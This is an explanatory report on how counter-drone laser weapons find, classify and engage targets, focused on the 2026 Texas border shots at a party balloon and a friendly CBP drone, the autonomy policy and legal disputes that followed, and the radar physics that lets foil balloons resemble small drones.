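# How counter-drone weapons mistake balloons and friendly drones for hostile drones

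## From a sensor contact to a shot

A counter-drone system combines sensors, software, operators and a weapon or jammer to find and stop drones. Armies and border agencies want these systems because small drones are cheap, hard to see and easy to fly over a fence. CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* reports that General Gregory Guillot, the head of US Northern Command, told lawmakers in 2024 of roughly 1,000 drone incursions a month at the border. Officials say drug cartels fly the drones to see where soldiers and agents are.

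A jammer disrupts a drone's radio signals, and on the border it often sends the drone back where it came from. Interceptor missiles can cost millions of dollars each. A high-energy laser heats the drone until something breaks. Its maker estimates that each shot costs about $3, though the weapon itself may cost $17 million or more. If the target was misidentified, a laser does more lasting damage than a jammer, because a drone that a jammer has turned back can usually fly again.

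Counter-drone weapons are sometimes fired at the wrong target. *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) describes two cases. In February 2026, border agents in Texas reportedly fired a laser at what turned out to be a party balloon. About two weeks later, the military shot down a drone belonging to the agents' own agency, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP).

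The laser in both cases was reportedly LOCUST, which BlueHalo developed and AeroVironment now sells. The Army's AMP-HEL (Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser) is a vehicle-mounted, 20-kilowatt-class LOCUST. *AV Delivers JLTV-Mounted LOCUST Laser Weapon Systems to US Army* (ASDNews, 2025) reports that the first two were mounted on light squad vehicles and a later batch, with a wider opening for the beam, on heavier trucks. The Texas crews did not have the newer LOCUST X3. *US Army targets 2028 for first high-energy laser counter-drone weapons* (Bernstein, 2026) reports that the Army does not expect its first X3 until the last quarter of fiscal year 2027.

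### The steps

Seven steps lead from the first faint signal to firing the beam. The steps overlap in real systems, and a crew under pressure may take two at once, but each has its own input and can go wrong in its own way.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar echoes, radio signals, heat, light | A contact: something is there | Software |
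| Tracking | Repeated contacts | A track: a series of detections that software attributes to one moving object | Software, often after an operator has picked the object |
| Classification | Movement, radar echo, camera image | A kind of object: drone, bird, balloon, aeroplane | Software, an operator at a screen, or both |
| Identification | Coded radio replies, flight notices, calls to other units | An owner: friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown | A person, with electronic aids |
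| Judgement of threat | Identity, course, location, intelligence reports | A view on whether the object endangers anyone | A person |
| Permission to fire | All of the above, plus law, orders and the state of the airspace | Yes or no | A commander, or an operator under standing orders |
| Engagement | A point to aim at, and the distance to it | A damaged drone | A person fires and software holds the beam |

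Each step passes its output to the next but tends to leave out how uncertain that output is. A radar return that might be a drone becomes a symbol on a map, and the symbol looks the same whether the evidence for it was strong or weak.

### How LOCUST finds and holds a target

LOCUST normally relies on an external sensor for the first detection. AeroVironment's data sheet, *LOCUST Directed Energy Counter-UAS System* (2026), lists a plug-and-play connection for "RF cueing" (radio-frequency) sensors, such as radars or receivers that pick up a drone's control signal. The company describes the design as "sensor agnostic" on its product page. For P-HEL, an earlier Army system on a pallet that used BlueHalo's laser, the U.S. Army names Liteye Systems and Anduril Industries as suppliers of the external sensors. Knowing that a site has a LOCUST is therefore not enough to determine which radar, if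 any, pointed it at an object, or how well that radar could tell drones from other things.

Once a cue arrives, the turret swings towards it. BlueHalo's *LOCUST Target Acquisition and Tracking System (TATS)* (2021) gives the most detailed public description of this step, though the fielded versions may differ. Two wide-view cameras, one for visible light and one for heat, pick up the object at 120 frames a second. A narrow-view camera in short-wave infrared then takes over at 500 to 2,500 frames a second, and a low-power laser lights the target so that this camera also works at night. A laser rangefinder measures the distance up to 25 times a second, which fixes the object's position in three dimensions and keeps the cameras in focus. The turret can also search and scan without a cue. Besides the unit, the crew needs a laptop and an Xbox controller.

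CBS News watched soldiers use the Army's version in a test near the border wall. The soldiers sat in a vehicle with the laser on its roof, tracked a small quadcopter using the game controller and a camera feed on a tablet-like display, and fired when they had it in sight. After a brief flash, the drone came down with a damaged propeller and no battery.

Holding a laser beam on a moving drone is difficult. *NPS Develops AI Solution to Automate Drone Defense with High Energy Lasers* (Linehan, 2025) describes the process for the US Navy's lasers, a different family of weapons with the same physics. The beam has to stay on one spot until the material there fails. If the drone moves and the beam does not follow exactly, the heat spreads over the surface and does little damage. The Navy operator therefore works out the drone's type and which way it is facing, picks a weak point, and keeps the beam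 on it, a task engineers call aimpoint maintenance.

The operator chooses the object, and the software does the fine steering, which a person could not do unaided with a game controller. A drone flying at 20 metres a second moves four centimetres between frames at 500 frames a second. BlueHalo claims its tracker's jitter is on the order of a microradian, an angle that spans one millimetre at one kilometre.

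All of this machinery can work without identifying the target. A tracker requires only contrast against the sky and predictable motion, and a shiny balloon may provide both. A steady lock is therefore good evidence that the beam will hit the object, but poor evidence that firing is justified.

### What is it, whose is it, and does it threaten anyone?

Classification means working out what kind of object has been detected, identification means working out whose it is, and threat judgement means assessing its purpose and whether it endangers anyone. Most of the confusion about counter-drone mistakes comes from mixing up these three steps. The balloon was misclassified, while the CBP object was in fact a drone and the mistake was about who owned it.

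Working out what an object is, who is flying it and whether it is dangerous takes different kinds of evidence. Shape, movement and heat help show what an object is, so a sharper camera might have saved the balloon, but it would have done much less for the CBP drone. Officials told CBS News that cartel drones generally look like small quadcopters, and even a perfect picture of one does not show who is flying it. That has to come from a radio reply or from another agency that has announced its flight. Knowing that a drone belongs to a stranger still does not show that it is dangerous, since the stranger may be filming a sunset.

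Linehan's account of the Navy sequence shows how easily the question of ownership can be left out. It starts with "a hostile drone", so the operator compares the image on the screen with a reference only to decide which type of drone it is. This is fine as a description of how to aim a laser, but it includes no step for finding out that the object is a balloon or belongs to a neighboring agency.

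The LOCUST documents have a similar gap. The data sheet advertises "advanced AI" and a weapon that helps with "tracking, identifying, and engaging" targets, and it describes tracking as automated. On threat evaluation, it says only that overlays on high-definition video give operators good data. An earlier brochure, BlueHalo's *LOCUST TATS* (2022), says the video goes to "decision makers" instead, but does not identify them. The data sheet does not explain whether software proposes a label such as "drone", what that label would be based on, or how the operator would learn that it was uncertain. It lists no device for querying a drone to determine whose it is. It lists a link to command networks, which could carry a warning about friendly flights if someone sent one.

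AeroVironment makes broader claims in its newer material. *AV Unveils LOCUST® X3* (2026) promises AI-enabled automation of detection, tracking and engagement, and says that the targeting software, PINPOINT, takes the burden off the operator. Yet *AV_Halo PINPOINT* (2025), the company's sheet for that software, describes an interface through which operators stop the drones. In March 2026, after both Texas shots, the company took part in a test at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Taylor (2026), in *High-energy laser system tested for counter-UAS operations by AeroVironment*, relays its statement that LOCUST demonstrated an automatic shut-off meant to limit fire to "validated targets". The statement, as Taylor gives it, doesn't specify whether a person or a program validates them. This matters because a shut-off that relies on a wrong label will let the shot through.

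Judging whether a drone is a threat depends partly on information that the laser's cameras can't capture. In August 2026 the military's border task force used the AMP-HEL laser to destroy three drones. Lawrence (2026) reports in *After back-to-back airspace blunders earlier this year, border task force shoots down* that the task force called the drones hostile because they were directly supporting activities that endangered troops and border agents. That claim is about how people on the ground were using the drones' pictures.

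Permission to fire also depends on the law and on what else is flying. A federal statute lets the US military act against drones that threaten its installations and missions at home, but gives it no general power to police the airspace, Scott Shtofman, a lawyer for a drone industry association, told Altman and Newdick. Colonel Robert Felicio, who commands a brigade on the border, told CBS News that his unit checks the requirements of the Federal Aviation Administration, the civil aviation regulator, before and after using the laser. The maker's data sheet does not cover who gives the order to fire, which is for the Army to decide.

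Tests and demonstrations seldom check whether soldiers can tell a hostile drone from a balloon or a friendly drone. The soldiers whom CBS News watched were shooting at a drone that other soldiers had just launched for them, so everyone present knew what it was, whose it was and that they were allowed to shoot it. The U.S. Army's *Soldiers Conduct High Energy Laser Training and Demonstration at Yuma Proving Ground* describes a demonstration of P-HEL in which soldiers with two weeks of training destroyed 18 targets, at least one each. This suggests that soldiers can learn to aim the weapon quickly, but it doesn't show whether they would have held fire at a balloon.

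### Who selects the target

People often sort such weapons by the place of the human. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves the particular target. With a human on the loop, the weapon can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Pentagon's own policy draws the line in other words. That policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and it turns on who selects the target:

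- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can do the same, but its design lets an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

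Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. By these definitions, the LOCUST that CBS News saw was working as a semi-autonomous weapon, because a soldier picked the drone and software then tracked it. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify possible targets, and even to time the shot, so long as the operator decides which target to engage. The operator cannot simply order it to hit any drone in the area, because a weapon that selected targets from a general class would be autonomous.

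The directive does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out of the earlier version that the phrase never appears in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 text does not use it either. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no number or test for "appropriate". Just Security notes that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations called the vagueness deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. The directive's related requirements are more concrete: realistic testing, trained operators, and controls that make clear what the person has to do and what the machine will do.

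Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations against objects arriving too fast or in numbers too large for people to handle. A base could therefore have a laser that shoots down incoming drones by itself, while a soldier supervises, without the senior officials' approval. The laser would still need ordinary testing and legal review.

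In June 2026 a presidential memorandum required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed around September, and no revised text seems to be public. The 2023 version applied to the shots of February 2026 in any case. The Pentagon is moving towards a supervisory role for operators. The Navy project that Linehan describes aims to move the operator from "in the loop" to "on the loop". *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine, approved by the Pentagon in April 2026, under which AI would start actions while people monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

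The category alone does not explain the Texas cases. If a person selected the balloon, human control did not prevent the mistake. The person may have had poor information, or may have accepted a machine's label too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as force against objects that commanders or operators did not intend to be targets. An operator who aims at a balloon believing it is a cartel drone does intend to hit that object, so on a literal reading this kind of mistaken shot might not count.

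### The two ways to be wrong

A wrongful engagement is the use of a weapon against an object that was not hostile, whatever the operator believed. It usually begins as a false alarm, in which the system reports a harmless object as a hostile drone, and leads to a shot only if the error gets through every later step. The opposite error is a missed threat, in which a hostile drone goes undetected or is mistaken for something harmless.

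With the same sensors and information, reducing mistaken shots means missing more hostile drones, and vice versa. A crew that waits for a clearer picture or another phone call will shoot fewer balloons, but will sometimes still be waiting when a hostile drone arrives. Better information can reduce both errors. The directive openly accepts this tradeoff. Its goal is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which it states does not mean never engaging targets.

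In a memorandum dated 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. This applies even if the object turns out to have been a balloon. Vincent does not mention a similar requirement to record the risk of hitting something harmless.

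## The two Texas shootings of February 2026

Until recently, US commanders were wary of firing lasers at drones over their own country. In October 2024 Jason Mayes, a test official at Northern Command, told reporters his main concern was that the beam might continue past its target and hit an aircraft, a satellite or hikers on a hill. Altman (2026) recalls those remarks in *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example Of Drone Defense*. A US official told him that the February 2026 shot near El Paso was, as far as the official knew, the first use of such a weapon against drones in the United States.

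Nearly everything known about that shot comes from anonymous officials. The closure of El Paso's airspace is better documented, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a public notice and journalists later obtained the messages that airport staff exchanged that night.

### The balloon near Fort Bliss

CBP had borrowed the laser from the Army. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the loan agreement in January 2026, a US official told Fox News. The military then trained CBP personnel to use the weapon, according to CBS News' *Why is the U.S. government exploring using high-energy lasers*. The laser was reportedly at Fort Bliss, an Army base that borders El Paso International Airport.

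The FAA had not finished checking whether the laser could endanger other aircraft. Its officials had warned the Pentagon that they would have to close the nearby airspace if they didn't get enough time and information, according to a New York Times report that Altman cites. The two sides planned to meet on 20 February. But the Pentagon wanted to use the laser around El Paso sooner, according to several government and airline sources cited in *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace* (Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026).

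CBP fired before the meeting could take place. NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) cites a US official who said the Pentagon had allowed CBP to shoot at what it believed was a cartel's drone. The object appeared to have been a party balloon made of Mylar, a shiny plastic film. Most accounts put the shot a day or two before the closure, but Altman, writing on 12 February, places it in the week before.

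On the evening of Tuesday 10 February, the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, decided to close the airspace. He did not alert the White House, the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, according to CBS News' *Airspace closure followed spat over drone-related tests and party balloon shoot-down*. At 10:47 p.m. an airport security manager emailed colleagues that all flights within 10 nautical miles had to stop at 11:30. NOTUS obtained nearly 100 such messages through public records laws. Its article *‘Mass Confusion’* describes airport staff calling one federal office after another and learning nothing. The FAA set the ban to cover altitudes up to 18,000 feet and last ten days. According to The New York Times' *The Night the Government Closed the Skies Over El Paso*, air traffic controllers spent the first hours guiding aircraft to land and telephoning medical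 evacuation services.

The next morning officials discussed the closure at a regular meeting in the White House chief of staff's office, and the FAA lifted it within minutes, sources told CBS News. NOTUS reports that it was lifted at 7 a.m. El Paso time, so the ban lasted about seven and a half hours. Airlines cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported, and some medical flights had to land elsewhere. A separate ten-day restriction near Santa Teresa, New Mexico, was still in place that Wednesday.

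The closure was set to last ten days, possibly because of a planned meeting between the FAA and the Pentagon. Muntean and colleagues point out that it would have ended on 21 February, the day after the meeting. The Independent's *How a party balloon sparked a feud between the FAA and Pentagon* offers another explanation, that officials had told the FAA they would use the laser during a ten-day window. The same article reports that CBP fired without informing the FAA. Both statements can be true if the FAA knew about the window but not about the specific shot.

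Two airline sources gave CBS News another reason for the closure. Their companies understood that the FAA could not predict where the government's own drones would be, because those drones had been leaving their usual flight paths. Two weeks later, soldiers near Fort Hancock had a similar problem.

### What the laser hit

The accounts disagree on whether the first shot hit anything. Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) states that the earlier firing "did not hit a target" but gives no source. AP's reporters had started with less information than some rivals. An early version of their story, HPPR's *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure* (2026), said it was unclear whether anyone had used the laser at all. Officials told NPR, Fox News and CBS News that the laser brought down a balloon.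 Some of these unnamed officials may be the same people, so there may be fewer witnesses than the number of outlets suggests. Even so, a hit is much better supported than a miss. AP may have meant only that the laser hit no drone, in which case the accounts don't conflict.

Reports differ on the number of balloons. Fox News and NPR describe one. Several sources told CBS News that the laser had shot down one, though the network's later explainer gives "at least one". NBC News Clone's *CBP shot down party balloons with anti-drone tech*, a reformatted copy of an NBC News report, cites four people who spoke of balloons in the plural. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) also refers to balloons in the plural. DroneXL, a trade blog, reports four Mylar balloons but gives no source for the number.

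The figure of four may come from a congressional aide, who said in a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post that CBP had reportedly taken down "four suspected cartel drones" with the laser. If CBP fired at four objects and later learned that some or all were balloons, most of the accounts are consistent. But the aide did not call them balloons, and the evidence supports only "at least one balloon".

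The Trump administration gave a different account. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said on 11 February that the FAA and the Pentagon had responded to "a cartel drone incursion" and neutralized the threat. One official told CBS News that the military's technology had disabled at least one cartel drone that week. The Pentagon would not say how many drones it had targeted, what it had done to them or when.

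The four people in the NBC report denied that a downed cartel drone had led to the closure. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, said lawmakers had also heard a different explanation. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said she had no information about drones at the border. Her remark is weak evidence, since both Escobar and Tony Gonzales, a Republican who represents a neighbouring district, consider cartel drones routine there.

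Airport staff did receive one federal document during the night, an unclassified note by an intelligence officer at the Department of Homeland Security, quoted in part by NOTUS. The officer wrote of efforts to counter "potential" drones from Mexico, used only for surveillance or smuggling, and explained that the FAA was protecting civil flights "should the military look to interdict the drones". The quoted passages don't mention any drone that had already been shot down, and they suggest that the FAA was worried about future laser shots.

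The administration has not shown that cartel drones crossing the border caused the closure. Some may well have crossed that week, and the laser may have hit one as well as a balloon. But drones cross often, and Muntean and colleagues note that airports have not historically closed because of them.

### The CBP drone near Fort Hancock

In late February, CBP launched a drone near Fort Hancock, a small border town about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. According to DefenseScoop, CBP had not notified Joint Task Force-Southern Border, the military command responsible for that stretch. Soldiers mistook the drone for a threat and destroyed it with a laser. In a New York Times report relayed by DroneXL, four officials said a preliminary internal review had also found that CBP did not notify the command.

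In a joint statement late on 26 February, the Pentagon, the FAA and CBP said that the military had acted against "a seemingly threatening unmanned aerial system operating within military airspace", far from towns and with no commercial aircraft nearby. They did not say whose drone it was. Members of Congress said it belonged to CBP, and US officials then confirmed this to Altman and Newdick.

In December 2025, Hegseth signed new guidance on drone defence at home. According to Altman's summary, it allowed the military to share drone tracks and sensor data with the Department of Homeland Security. But this data can't replace a flight notice, which comes from the drone's owner before any sensor has detected the drone.

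The FAA responded to the shot by enlarging its existing flight restriction around Fort Hancock. The enlarged restriction was to last until 24 June and did not affect commercial flights. Air ambulances and rescue aircraft could still enter if they first contacted the regional air traffic control centre in Albuquerque, which would coordinate with the task force to give soldiers advance notice. The published accounts mention no similar procedure for CBP's drones.

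News reports give two dates for the shot. An early Associated Press story in the Texas Tribune put it on Thursday 26 February, and *Pentagon and FAA to conduct anti-drone laser tests* (Ding, 2026) repeated that date in March. But Altman and Newdick report that federal officials confirmed an incident on Wednesday the 25th. CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas* also gives Wednesday, and explains that the strike came to light only after the FAA closed the airspace late on Thursday. In April, *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico* (Shepardson, 2026) gave the 25th as well. The 25th is more likely to be right, because a reporter could easily mistake the day of the announcement for the day of the shot. The Associated Press later changed its wording so that "Thursday" referred to when members of Congress spoke.

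Sources also disagree about the drone's size. US officials told Altman and Newdick that it was small. DroneXL reports that it cost about $30 million and attributes the figure to congressional aides who spoke with Reuters. The Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post quotes aides at length but does not include that figure. DroneXL also notes that CBP flies large surveillance aircraft such as the MQ-9 Guardian. Defense Daily's *Small Drones Improve Border Patrol’s Operations But Limitations Exist, DHS IG Says* confirms that the Border Patrol, part of CBP, has used small drones for several years.

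A small drone could hardly cost $30 million, so one account must be wrong. The officials who called it small were confirming details directly to reporters, while the price came through at least two intermediaries. It is therefore safer to assume the drone was small, though CBP has not publicly identified the model. Its size matters for judging the mistake, because a small CBP drone might look much like a cartel's from the ground, while misidentifying an aircraft with the wingspan of an airliner would be a far stranger error.

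### What the government has not released

The administration has classified both incidents, according to a letter by Senator Tammy Duckworth, the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee. This helps explain why so little technical information is public. The published accounts include no radar or camera data from either shot. They also omit what the operators saw on their screens, whether software had labelled the objects as drones, and what rule the crews used in deciding to fire.

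Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the first mistake came from a software label, the crew's reading of the image or a superior who overruled someone's doubts. The public evidence is consistent with all three, and each would need a different remedy.

More is known about the Fort Hancock shooting. The missing notice explains why the soldiers did not know the drone was friendly, but not what made it "seemingly threatening", since most unknown drones do not appear to be a threat. The drone may have flown towards troops or followed a route that smugglers use. Or the crew may have treated any unannounced drone in that airspace as hostile, in which case that rule would have been at fault.

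### Approval or coordination?

The legal argument after the shootings centered on section 130i of title 10 of the US Code, which gives the military its limited power against drones in the United States. Hegseth's December guidance expanded the statute's practical reach by removing a "fence-line" limit on how far out a base commander could defend. A US official told Altman that the limits are now the range of the equipment and the ability to coordinate with local authorities, and that no statute rules out lasers.

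In the week of the second shot, the Pentagon and CBP told congressional aides that the Pentagon did not need the FAA's permission, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Mark Ditlevson, then seeking confirmation as an assistant secretary of defense, defended that position before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 26 February. In DroneXL's account of the exchange, he argued that the law requires the Pentagon to "coordinate" with the FAA, not to obtain its approval. Senator Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, replied, "The coordination failed," but allowed that the FAA might share the blame.

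In a letter of 13 March, Senator Duckworth objected that section 130i also requires the Pentagon and the FAA to carry out a "risk-based assessment" of the effect on the airspace before the military uses its power (Office of Senator Duckworth, 2026). On her reading, the Pentagon could fire without the FAA's consent, but only after that assessment.

The two sides also disagree about how well they coordinated. Ditlevson spoke of 14 months of coordination before the El Paso closure, and sources told CBS News that the FAA had received assurances that commercial flights were in no danger. According to Duckworth, the FAA says the Pentagon did not supply the data needed for a safety assessment. She also quotes Bedford as telling a closed briefing that "it was not well coordinated". Duffy, who oversees the FAA, said publicly that closing the airspace had not been a mistake and that he did not think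 poor communication was the problem.

The timing supports Duckworth on one point. The FAA was still working on its safety assessment when CBP fired, and it announced the result two months later. Fourteen months of talks do not amount to a completed assessment. It is unclear whether the FAA's review was the assessment the law requires, and whether the law requires one before each deployment or only once for each type of weapon.

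The Pentagon's defence of the El Paso shot has a further problem, because section 130i gives power to the military and it was CBP personnel who fired. The Department of Homeland Security has its own drone law, section 124n of title 6. Scott Shtofman, the drone industry lawyer, told Altman that this law covers only certain facilities or assets and "only applies in defined threat situations". Altman believes that legal limits on the military were a large part of why CBP was involved. None of the accounts names the facility or asset that CBP was protecting, so it is hard to tell which power the crew was using or whether they stayed within it.

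This dispute was only about the danger to aeroplanes. The FAA wanted to know where the beam might go, and its reviewers would not have been present to identify the target. If CBP had waited for the meeting on 20 February, it would not have fired at that balloon, but its crew would have been no better at recognizing balloons.

### Inquiries

In her March letter, Duckworth asked the inspectors general of the Departments of Transportation, Homeland Security and Defense to investigate both shots together. Inspectors general are internal watchdogs with access to their agencies' records, including classified ones. She wanted them to determine how the agencies decided to use the lasers and close the airspace, whether officials obeyed the law, how great the risk to civilian aircraft was, and whether the agencies classified too much. None of the three offices appears to have published its findings.

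Criticism came from both parties. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said coordination "fell far below what should have happened", DefenseScoop reported. Three senior House Democrats blamed the White House for sidestepping a bipartisan bill that would have required training for counter-drone operators and addressed coordination between agencies. *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport* (Lopez, 2026) reports that in June a House committee adopted two amendments by Vasquez, a New Mexico Democrat, to the annual defence bill. They would make the Pentagon explain the airport closure and report on its coordination with the FAA and the Department of Homeland Security. The amendments still had to pass the full House.

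### The White Sands tests and the April agreement

The military and the FAA moved faster on the danger to aircraft. On 7 and 8 March they tested the Army's AMP-HEL laser at White Sands. Ding quotes the military as saying that the test was meant to "specifically address FAA safety concerns". DefenseScoop reports that the testers fired the laser for several seconds, at its maximum effective range, at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767. Defence officials said that it caused no damage to civilian aeroplanes. The testers also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to see whether this would stop the weapon from firing.

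Officials said the safety system did stop the laser from firing during the test. The system picks up signals that aircraft transmit and blocks the shot. At one point the laser shut itself off, and the testers later worked out that it had detected an airliner approaching an Albuquerque airport miles away. Colonel Scott McLellan, deputy director of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, said of the weapon that "you almost have to force it to fire".

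This is good evidence that the laser can avoid an airliner with a working transmitter, but poor evidence about the February mistakes. A party balloon transmits nothing, so a safety system that detects aircraft by their signals would not stop a shot at one. The CBP drone may have been transmitting something the laser could have recognized, but the accounts leave this unclear. McLellan said that the testers used "threat aircraft and friendly aircraft and unknown aircraft" and that the system held its fire in several scenarios, but he did not explain whether it had told friendly aircraft from hostile ones or had simply reacted to any aircraft in the beam's path.

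The tested weapon also may not have been the one that CBP fired. CBS News described CBP's laser as "palletized", which fits the Army's older P-HEL better than the vehicle-mounted AMP-HEL. DefenseScoop, however, treats the tested laser as the one behind both closures. The two systems are closely related, but their safety controls may differ.

On 10 April the FAA (2026) and the Pentagon announced what they called a landmark safety agreement. They said they had completed a safety assessment, which found that proper controls were in place and that the laser did "not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". Shepardson reported that the agreement allowed the government to use the laser along the southern border. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force declined to give DefenseScoop the text of the agreement.

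The public announcement of the agreement covers passenger aircraft, pilots, navigation equipment and air traffic services. Based on what is public, the agreement settled the FAA's dispute with the Pentagon but did not address the causes of the two mistaken shots. The announcement does not mention how a crew should confirm that a target is a drone, or require CBP to tell the military before it launches one of its own drones. The unpublished text may do both.

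### The laser's return

Northern Command said the laser entered regular border operations on 24 August (WBAP, *Lasers, Not Missiles*, 2026). On the night of 25 to 26 August, it brought down three drones in the Rio Grande Valley, at the other end of Texas from El Paso. Officials did not at first disclose whether the drones had been over the United States or Mexico (Corpi, *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border*, 2026). By early September, the claimed total had reached 11 drones in about ten days.

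This time the military fired the weapon. The task force was acting under Northern Command in support of CBP, DefenseScoop reported. That removes one weakness of the El Paso arrangement, in which a border agency fired a borrowed Army weapon, but not the weakness that showed at Fort Hancock, where soldiers also fired. Military officials told CBS News of regular coordination with the FAA, but the network did not report a similar arrangement for CBP flights.

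The military says it has stopped 300 cartel-linked drones since the start of 2026, so the laser accounts for fewer than one in 25 of them. Jammers presumably stopped most of the rest. Officials also reported that drone activity in the Rio Grande Valley had fallen by roughly 75% since the laser arrived. They acknowledged that the cartels might have moved to other routes. The figure also covers less than two weeks, which is a short time to measure a trend.

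CBS News calls the August shots the laser's debut and describes the El Paso episode as part of months of training. Calling it training is generous, because CBP fired at something it believed was a cartel drone. The laser has 11 claimed successes and no known mistakes only if February is left out, when the known shots on the border included at least two at objects that were not hostile.

The count of 11 successes also comes from the military. The task force's commander, Major General Curtis Taylor, said that cartels increasingly use drones to help smuggle people, according to Unmanned Airspace's *US military shoots down “cartel-linked” drones with high-energy laser*. The reports do not describe the evidence linking each drone to a cartel. In the week after the first August shots, the Army awarded AeroVironment a $465 million contract, its first for high-energy lasers.

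## Why radar and radio sensors confuse balloons with drones

No radar data from the Fort Bliss shot is public, but the physics of radar explains how a party balloon can look like a drone. A radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes, which show an object's direction and distance, how fast it is approaching or receding, and how strongly it reflects the waves. A drifting balloon can match a small drone on all of these measurements.

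### How large a balloon appears to a radar

Engineers express the strength of an echo as a radar cross-section, which is how large an object appears to a radar, in square metres. *Comparative Analysis of Radar Cross Section Based UAV Classification Techniques* (2021) gives the formal definition:

σ = 4πR² × |Es|² / |Ei|², for very large R

Ei is the strength of the radar wave arriving at the object, and Es is the strength of the scattered wave at a distance R from it. The factor 4πR², the area of a sphere of radius R, cancels the weakening of the echo as it spreads out, so σ does not change with the object's distance from the radar. σ depends on the radar's frequency and polarization, and on the object's shape, material and angle.

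Plastic film alone is almost transparent to radar, but the film of a foil balloon is coated with aluminium. Although this coating is far thinner than a hair, it conducts well, so the balloon reflects radar as a metal object would. A coating with a resistance of one ohm per square reflects about 99% of the power that strikes it.

A metal sphere much larger than the radar's wavelength has a radar cross-section equal to the area of its shadow, πr². For a radius of 0.2 metres, that is about 0.13 square metres. A small quadcopter is mostly plastic, and its cross-section is commonly put at about 0.01 square metres. By these figures, a balloon that reflects like this sphere would return an echo almost 13 times as strong as the quadcopter's.

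The balloon's radar cross-section is 12.6 times the quadcopter's, but a radar can detect it only about 1.9 times as far away. The radar signal weakens with the square of the distance on the way out and again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. Maximum detection range therefore grows with the fourth root of the cross-section. A radar that first detects the quadcopter at 2 kilometres would first detect the balloon at about 3.8 kilometres.

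Measured drones reflect more radar energy than the round figure suggests. *Radar Cross Section Based Statistical Recognition of UAVs at Microwave Frequencies* (2021) reports the average radar cross sections of six drone models at two frequencies. The table converts these averages from decibels to square metres and compares each drone with the ideal spherical balloon.

| Drone | Cross-section at 15 GHz (m²) | Balloon's detection range relative to the drone's | Cross-section at 25 GHz (m²) | Balloon's detection range relative to the drone's |
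|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mavic Pro | 0.020 | 1.6 | 0.024 | 1.5 |
| DJI Phantom 4 Pro | 0.031 | 1.4 | 0.058 | 1.2 |
| DJI Matrice 100 | 0.034 | 1.4 | 0.079 | 1.1 |
| Trimble zx5 | 0.036 | 1.4 | 0.109 | 1.0 |
| DJI Inspire 1 | 0.038 | 1.4 | 0.078 | 1.1 |
| DJI Matrice 600 | 0.068 | 1.2 | 0.185 | 0.9 |

Other measurements fall in the same range. *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities* (2022) cites 0.02 square metres for the DJI Flame Wheel F450, and *Compact-Range RCS Measurements and Modeling of Small Drones* (2019) cites the equivalent of about 0.05 for a Phantom 3 at 24 GHz. The balloon's advantage over real drones is thus closer to 1.5 than to 1.9, and it disappears for the largest drones at the higher frequency. Echoes this close in strength are more likely to be confused.

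Real foil balloons are pillow-shaped rather than spherical, because they are made from two flat sheets sealed at the edge and filled with gas. A flattened ball 40 centimetres across and 20 centimetres thick roughly matches this shape. Most of the echo from a smooth metal surface comes from the spot that squarely faces the radar, and the radar cross-section is π times the product of the two radii of curvature there. This gives the balloon a cross-section of about 0.5 square metres face-on and about 0.03 edge-on, the latter matching the Phantom 4 Pro's average at 15 GHz. As the balloon turns in the wind, the strength of its echo can vary by a factor of 16, and seams and wrinkles will make the real pattern less regular.

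A drone's echo also fluctuates as the drone turns, so a fluctuating echo does not prove that the target is a balloon. The 2021 statistical study uses this variation to recognize drones, fitting a statistical model to each of six types. That may help distinguish a Mavic from a Matrice, but the study did not model balloons. Birds can also be confused with small drones because their radar cross-sections are similar at some frequencies. According to the 2019 paper, this similarity could raise the false alarm rate.

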